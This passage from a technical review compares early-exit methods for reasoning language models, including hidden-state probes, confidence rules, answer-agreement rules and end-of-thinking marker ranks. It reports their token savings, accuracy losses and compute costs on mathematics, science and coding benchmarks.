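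LYNX's results are consistent with this. At a confidence level of 0.95, QwQ-32B lost 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on MATH-500, 6.7 on AIME 2024 and 7.5 on AMC 2023, another competition. The last two losses are only two problems in 30 and three in 40, so they are weak evidence. Recalibrating on a sample of the new questions would restore the guarantee for a single cue, if their correct answers are known.

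### BLADE: more checkpoints and stricter labels

A model may reach the answer several sentences before it writes "wait", but LYNX can't stop it until then. BLADE, a four-stage method from Fu and colleagues, therefore also checks at the end of every sentence.

In the first stage, labeling, the researchers force the model to answer 16 times instead of once at each checkpoint in the training traces. They label the checkpoint sufficient if all 16 answers are right and insufficient if all 16 are wrong, and discard it otherwise. This removes labels that depend on luck, but it also removes most borderline cases. A state from which the model answers correctly 90% of the time would produce 16 right answers only 19% of the time. The probe therefore trains on few of the states where deciding whether to stop is hardest.

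To choose which layers to read, the researchers train a large probe on all layers, then train a selector to find four layers that reproduce its predictions. They repeat the selection ten times and fit a small probe to the four layers chosen most often. In Qwen3-8B, the average overlap between two selections (shared layers divided by all layers in either selection) was only 0.12, compared with about 0.07 for random choices from 36 layers. The probes were still about equally accurate, with an AUROC of around 0.87. Information about sufficiency therefore seems to be spread across many layers rather than concentrated in the chosen four.

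The third stage uses 192 questions to set conformal thresholds. These questions come from the same five mathematics benchmarks as the 1,727 test questions, which avoids much of the problem LYNX has when the kind of question changes.

BLADE stops as soon as an expression of self-doubt passes its threshold. Ordinary sentence ends are more frequent and less reliable, so BLADE stops at them only when two in a row pass. On MATH-500, this gave a better trade-off at high accuracy than stopping at the first passing checkpoint of either kind.

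Averaged over the benchmarks and four threshold settings, BLADE reduced Qwen3-8B's tokens by 24.8%, from 7,837 to 5,896, and its accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.2%. For Qwen3-4B, tokens fell by 15.8% and accuracy from 75.8% to 75.6%. Fu and colleagues also trained a LYNX-style probe on the same models. With that probe, Qwen3-8B used 6,650 tokens and its accuracy was 76.2%, so BLADE saved another 754 tokens but lowered accuracy by one more percentage point.

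Accuracy fell more on MATH-500 than on average. At the settings Fu and colleagues report for MATH-500, accuracy dropped from 89.8% to 85.6% on Qwen3-8B and from 92.0% to 86.9% on Qwen3-4B. For each benchmark, they chose the setting with the best combined score for accuracy and savings, which on MATH-500 meant one with large savings.

These losses also show that BLADE's $\delta$ settings are not error rates for whole traces. The four settings range from 0.2% to 1%, but early exits that lower accuracy by four or five points must give wrong answers on at least 4% or 5% of questions. The rank formula also supports this. A $\delta$ of 0.2% requires at least 499 calibration scores, and 192 questions can supply that many only if each checkpoint counts separately.

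Fu and colleagues report that reading four layers instead of all of them cut the probe's training time per pass through the data from about 40 seconds to 4. They don't report how long the models took to answer, so it is unclear how much time BLADE saves in practice by using fewer tokens.

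## Does reading hidden states beat simpler ways of stopping?

Researchers usually compare an exit rule with letting the model finish its trace. Almost any rule that shortens long traces will save tokens in that comparison, even if it uses no probe. Fewer studies compare probes directly with simpler rules, and in those, whether probes do better depends on the task and on which kinds of overhead the researchers count.

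### Rules that need no probe

The simplest rule is a fixed token budget. The software cuts every trace after the same number of tokens and forces an answer.

DEER, short for Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning, uses the model's confidence. When the model writes a word such as "wait", the software forces an answer. If the answer has $l$ tokens and the most likely token at position $j$ has probability $p_j$, the confidence is

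$$C = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_l)^{1/l}.$$

Probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 give a confidence of about 0.95. The trace ends if the confidence passes a threshold, which *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) set at 0.9 in its experiments. Otherwise, the software discards the forced answer and the trace continues. Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their forced answers, so DEER also requires them to follow the answer with the marker that closes their reasoning. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested each condition alone on MATH-500, and the closing marker gave higher accuracy than the confidence score.

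Agreement rules, such as Dynasor and Answer Convergence, make the model answer at regular intervals and stop its reasoning when several answers in a row match. Another kind of rule stops the reasoning when the end-of-reasoning marker ranks high among the possible next tokens.

These rules use hidden states only through the model's output. A trained probe reads the hidden states directly and doesn't require the model to give an answer at every check.

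### What forced answers cost

In the earlier example of an 8,000-token trace, stopping at token 3,500 saves 4,500 tokens, or 56%. If the rule forces 14 answers of 30 tokens each along the way, it adds 420 tokens, and the saving falls to 51%.

The length of a forced answer depends on where the software cuts it off. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) reports averages of 4 to 11 tokens when generation stopped at the first line break. Without that cutoff, some models added an explanation, and the average reached 43 tokens. How these tokens are counted can change which stopping method saves more. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a rule that forced answers repeatedly saved 45.7% of the tokens when answers were counted at their measured length, but only 23.8% when each was counted as 48 tokens. A fixed budget saved 34.1% under the first count and 33.1% under the second.

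Reprocessing can cost much more. To give a forced answer, the model needs the question and the whole trace so far. If the server still has the attention values for that text, the model can branch off without reprocessing it. Otherwise it has to process the text again for the forced answer, and once more to resume the trace. In the example, 14 checks spaced 250 tokens apart would add about 49,000 reprocessed tokens, not counting the question. At a quarter of the price of a generated token, roughly what a commercial service without caching might charge, these would cost the same as 12,250 generated tokens. Stopping early would then cost twice as much as finishing the trace.

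A probe that reads hidden states while the model writes needs only one forced answer, when the reasoning stops. At the same price, the total would be 3,500 tokens of reasoning, 30 tokens of answer and one reprocessing equivalent to 875 tokens, which would still save 45%.

Forced answers can use more tokens than stopping early saves, even when reprocessing isn't counted. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* reproduced DEER and counted every token DEER generated. On GPQA-Diamond, with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, DEER used about four times as many tokens as full reasoning.

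### A fixed budget, forced answers and hidden states compared

Dong and colleagues set the same limit on how many questions each stopping rule could lose. They count a question as lost if the model would have answered it correctly after full reasoning but answers wrongly when the rule stops it. They accepted a setting only if a statistical test on calibration questions showed, with 95% confidence, that it would lose at most 5% of all questions. From the settings that passed, they chose the one that used the least compute.

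An experiment with Qwen3-8B compared a fixed budget with two learned rules. LearnStop forces an answer at up to 14 checkpoints and gives a logistic regression eight features, including the model's confidence, whether its answer has changed and how many tokens it has written. HiddenStop applies a logistic regression to one layer's hidden state at the same checkpoints and forces an answer only when it stops the reasoning. Both rules were trained to predict whether stopping was safe, and stopping always counts as safe on a question the model would get wrong anyway. The table shows the share of tokens saved or, where reprocessing is counted, the share of total computation saved.

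| Questions | Price of a reprocessed token | Fixed budget | LearnStop | HiddenStop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Free | 13.7% | 25.2% | 14.1% |
| MATH-500 | A quarter of a generated token | 7.1% | 0% | 9.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Free | 31.1% | 26.0% | 18.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | A quarter of a generated token | 22.5% | 0% | 14.7% |

When reprocessing isn't counted as compute, reading hidden states has no clear advantage. HiddenStop matches the fixed budget on MATH-500 and trails both alternatives on MMLU-Pro. These results are averages over 50 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves. Across the splits, the difference between HiddenStop and the fixed budget on MATH-500 ranged from −11.5 to +8.3 percentage points.

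Counting reprocessing changes how the methods rank. LearnStop's repeated checks then add so much to its total that it falls back to full reasoning and saves nothing, while HiddenStop ranks first on MATH-500. LearnStop could check less often, but with reprocessing counted at this rate, even a version with two checkpoints would save less than the fixed budget on MATH-500. The rate is an assumption, however. HiddenStop needs a server that exposes the model's hidden states, and on such a server reprocessing may take little time. When Dong and colleagues switched off the cache on theirs, LearnStop's time per generated token was only 2 to 4% above that of full reasoning.

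HiddenStop's probe was also weak. Its AUROC was 0.69 on MATH-500 and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, while BLADE's probes reached about 0.87 on the same model. These figures aren't directly comparable, because BLADE discarded borderline cases. HiddenStop reads whatever token falls at a checkpoint, such as the 1,024th, whereas Zhang and colleagues' probe reads the end of a passage that has just produced an answer. Using other layers and adding the token count didn't help HiddenStop. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one linear classifier on one model and two tasks, and that a stronger classifier may do better.

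The fixed budget does well on MMLU-Pro because it also cuts short the traces of questions that the model can't answer. Such questions make up 18 to 41% of the benchmark, depending on the model, and account for 12 to 20 percentage points of the budget's savings. In free-form mathematics with Qwen3 models, where they make up only 3 to 8%, LearnStop saved 10 to 17 points more than the budget. A fixed budget also works poorly when some answers settle very late. On GPQA-Diamond it saved less than 5%, because one in ten of the questions that the model could answer needed more than 5,800 tokens.

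Across 15 combinations of model and task, the fixed budget saved an average of 20.5% and LearnStop 22.7%. Dong and colleagues also tested four rules that each use a single signal: confidence, entropy, agreement, or a jump in confidence. Even the best of the four, chosen separately for each task, saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. An exit rule that saves 20% relative to full reasoning may therefore save no more than a well-chosen fixed budget would.

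### Tokens saved and time saved

Fewer tokens don't always mean a faster answer, as SpecExit's slowdown on AIME showed. SpecExit's developers, Yang and colleagues, also tested DEER on GSM8K. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it cut the average response from 1,414 tokens to 960 but increased total running time by 48%. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it cut tokens by 30% and time by 23%. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* also reports that DEER was slower than full reasoning on two other models, and attributes the slowdown to the forced answers. DEER's developers, by contrast, report that it reduced running time by 28 to 40%.

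Reprocessing alone probably doesn't explain the slowdowns, because it slowed Dong and colleagues' server very little. Running time on that server fell almost exactly in proportion to the number of tokens generated. On MATH-500, LearnStop took 80% as long as full reasoning, and the fixed budget took 93% as long. Each forced answer is also a separate request, with overhead that depends on the serving software.

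The average can hide how long the slowest requests take. On MMLU-Pro, the slowest tenth of responses took at least 139 seconds with full reasoning, 63 seconds with LearnStop and 48 seconds with the fixed budget. The budget affects these requests most because it shortens only the long traces.

SpecExit's comparison with DEER is the strongest direct evidence for reading hidden states. Across six benchmarks and two models, SpecExit used fewer tokens in 11 of 12 cases and was more accurate in eight. It was faster in all 12, but the speed comparison is uneven because SpecExit also uses speculative decoding.

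### Stable answers that later change

Agreement between forced answers can be a misleading sign that a model has finished, because an answer can repeat before the model has solved the problem. Dong and colleagues give an example in which the ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old Allen will be in ten years. Forced answers from Qwen3-32B after 0 and 128 tokens were both 99, Allen's present age, so a rule that stopped after two matching answers would have returned 99. The next two were 112 and 119, and the model gave the correct answer, 109, only from token 512 onward.

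Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, measured how often answers that look stable are wrong. They saved finished traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, and forced the models to answer at points along each trace. For the 7B model on MATH-500, they took the answer at the first point where three in a row matched with no sign of hesitation. Those answers were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% at the end of the same traces.

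Requiring more agreement helps, but it eliminates the savings from stopping early. The results below pool all three benchmarks and both models, with a check every 128 tokens.

| Matching answers required | Tokens saved | Stops on an answer that the trace later abandons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.8% | 60.3% |
| 3 | 75.9% | 33.7% |
| 12 | 32.0% | 10.6% |
| 24 | 12.9% | 7.0% |
| 30 | 8.2% | 7.2% |

When the rule required 12 matching answers, 216 stops returned an answer that the model would have changed if it had continued. In 155 of these, the model would have corrected a wrong answer. In 45, it would have replaced one wrong answer with another, and in 16 it would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Some imbalance is unavoidable because most of these traces end correctly, which gives early stopping more chances to lose a right answer than to save one. MATH-500 supplies 88% of the traces,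 so the result mainly applies to that benchmark.

One reason for the failures is that a forced answer may be a placeholder. In one trace, the forced answer was 0 at 27 checks in a row, from token 64 to token 1,728, before the model worked out the correct value of −24/25. Mo and colleagues also used two phrases to force answers at the same points in a trace. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace, compared with 16% near the end. Early forced answers therefore depend heavily on the phrase used.

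Mo and colleagues then tested 3,520 agreement rules against three standards fixed in advance. The strictest allowed a loss of one percentage point in accuracy and required a saving of at least 10%, and the loosest allowed 3.5 points and required 30%. No agreement rule met any of the standards, while DEER met all three, and its most cautious setting saved 28.2% with a loss of 0.33 points. Part of DEER's advantage comes from checking at words like "wait" instead of at fixed intervals, but the signal it uses matters more, since checking agreement at the same positions saved only 3.9% within the one-point limit.

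The size of this failure depends on how the researchers average the results. When they gave the small competition sets the same weight as MATH-500, the best agreement rule within the one-point limit saved 0.2%. When they weighted every problem equally, the best rule saved 9.1%, just short of the standard. On AIME 2024 alone, the results are too noisy to rank DEER against the agreement rules.

DEER's success here is compatible with the weak results for confidence in Dong and colleagues' comparison. Dong and colleagues checked confidence at 14 fixed positions and required statistical assurance about questions lost by stopping early. Mo and colleagues did not compare DEER with a fixed budget or test a hidden-state probe. A probe trained to predict correctness is at least trained on examples of repeated wrong answers, but it may not learn to reject them.

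Agreement between answers can still help as a second check. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* introduces PUMA, which uses a small text model to detect when a step mostly repeats the one before it. PUMA forces answers only after detecting such a step, then checks that they agree and that the model is confident. It saved an average of 26.2% of tokens across five models with no loss of accuracy. Answer Convergence, which relies on agreement alone, lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average accuracy from 58.0% to 35.1%.

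### Watching the end-of-thinking marker

Stopping too soon can also make the written answer longer. In *Stop Spinning Wheels*, Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025) cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning on AIME 2024 after 1,000 tokens, and the model wrote 5,803 tokens in its answer. When they cut it off after 2,000 tokens, the answer took 3,563. Accuracy was 56.7% both times, so stopping later used fewer tokens in total (5,563 instead of 6,803).

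They divide reasoning into three stages. In the first, the trace is too short, and cutting it off gives a short answer that is often wrong. In the second, the model makes up for the missing reasoning by working through the problem in its answer. In the third, the answer stays short and accuracy stops improving. The best place to stop is the start of the third stage, usually when the model completes its first full solution.

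To find this point cheaply, Wei, Pang and colleagues track the rank of the end-of-thinking marker among the possible next tokens, sentence by sentence. They marked the right exit points in MATH-500 traces, trained decision trees on the ranks, and simplified the result to four conditions. The trace ends if any one of them holds:

- The marker is in the top 5.
- It is in the top 10, and was in the top 50, 100 and 1,000 one, two and three sentences earlier.
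- It has been in the top 20 for three sentences in a row.
- It has been in the top 50 for six sentences in a row.

The table gives averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: tokens | Accuracy | Qwen3-32B: tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 14,259 | 65.2% | 12,197 | 72.4% |
| Fixed budget | 8,702 | 56.7% | 8,660 | 66.5% |
| DEER | 13,222 | 66.5% | 11,649 | 72.2% |
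| Marker rank | 8,052 | 66.7% | 8,592 | 73.4% |

The rank rule saves far more than DEER at about the same accuracy, and it avoids the fixed budget's losses on these hard questions. It is a serious alternative to hidden-state probes because it also avoids repeated forced answers and needs only the next-token scores. However, Wei, Pang and colleagues did not compare it with a trained probe. They tested only Qwen3 models, so the rank limits may need adjusting for other models.

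### Deciding before the trace begins

The same signals could decide whether a model should reason at all. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, put a ready-made thought in the trace, such as a statement that the thinking is finished, and then applied the exit rules. The model answered directly if the score was high enough and reasoned as usual otherwise. They tested Zhang and colleagues' probe, DEER, an entropy rule, Dynasor and several prompts on three distilled R1 models.

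No method won consistently. The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Method | GSM8K: accuracy | Tokens | MATH-500: accuracy | Tokens | GPQA-Diamond: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reason | 92.3% | 1,687 | 93.0% | 4,100 | 47.5% | 8,447 |
| Hidden-state probe | 91.6% | 1,394 | 92.2% | 3,950 | 47.0% | 8,190 |
| DEER | 92.6% | 1,476 | 93.2% | 3,912 | 47.0% | 8,269 |
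| Entropy | 92.2% | 1,505 | 92.6% | 3,871 | 48.0% | 6,693 |

These figures are optimistic because Tan and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand to get the best results. The paper lists a 27.5% saving for the probe on MATH-500, but its own token counts give less than 4%. There was little to gain with the 32B model, because it often reasoned at length in its answer when it skipped the reasoning trace.

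The probe's calibration varied more across datasets than DEER's did. On the 7B model, the probe's calibration error was lower than DEER's on MATH-500 (0.13 versus 0.19) but higher on AIME 2025 (0.40 versus 0.15) and GPQA-Diamond (0.53 versus 0.35). The difficulty confound is strongest here because there is no reasoning yet to judge.

### When reading hidden states pays

A hidden-state rule requires access to the model's internal activations, which commercial services don't normally provide. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to reason less, which may save more tokens. Dong and colleagues tested AdaptThink-7B, a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B that its developers trained to skip reasoning on easy questions. On MATH-500, it used 56% fewer tokens than the original without losing accuracy, while the best exit rule in the same comparison saved 25%. But on MMLU-Pro, AdaptThink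 saved fewer tokens than a fixed token budget did, and its accuracy fell by 9.5 percentage points.

Reading hidden states is most attractive for tasks where it is hard to make the model give an early answer. Yang and colleagues observe that a phrase such as "Final Answer is" gets a short answer in mathematics, but in programming the model often keeps writing. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, *Stop When Reasoning Converges* found that Dynasor used three times as many tokens as full reasoning with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, while DEER saved only 1.6%. SpecExit needs no forced answers. On HumanEval+ with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it was right more often than DEER (89.6% compared with 86.6%) but used slightly more tokens (4,319 compared with 4,079).

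A probe also has an advantage when reprocessing the trace takes a lot of compute, especially if the trace is long and checked many times. If the server can branch from its cache, or if reprocessing is fast, the quality of the signal matters more than the compute needed to read it, and a rule that reads forced answers may be better.

Finally, the probe needs training and calibration questions similar to the ones it will be used on. Dong and colleagues moved the fixed budget and LearnStop between tasks, but not HiddenStop. Each of the two exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 pairs of tasks, mostly when the new task needed longer reasoning. With Qwen3-8B, LearnStop lost 21.6% of the questions when moved from GSM8K to MATH-500. A hidden-state probe has no obvious protection against this. Recalibrating on the new task brought the average loss back under 5% in every pair. Certifying that limit with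 95% confidence takes at least 59 labeled questions, and with only 59 the rule can't lose any of them.
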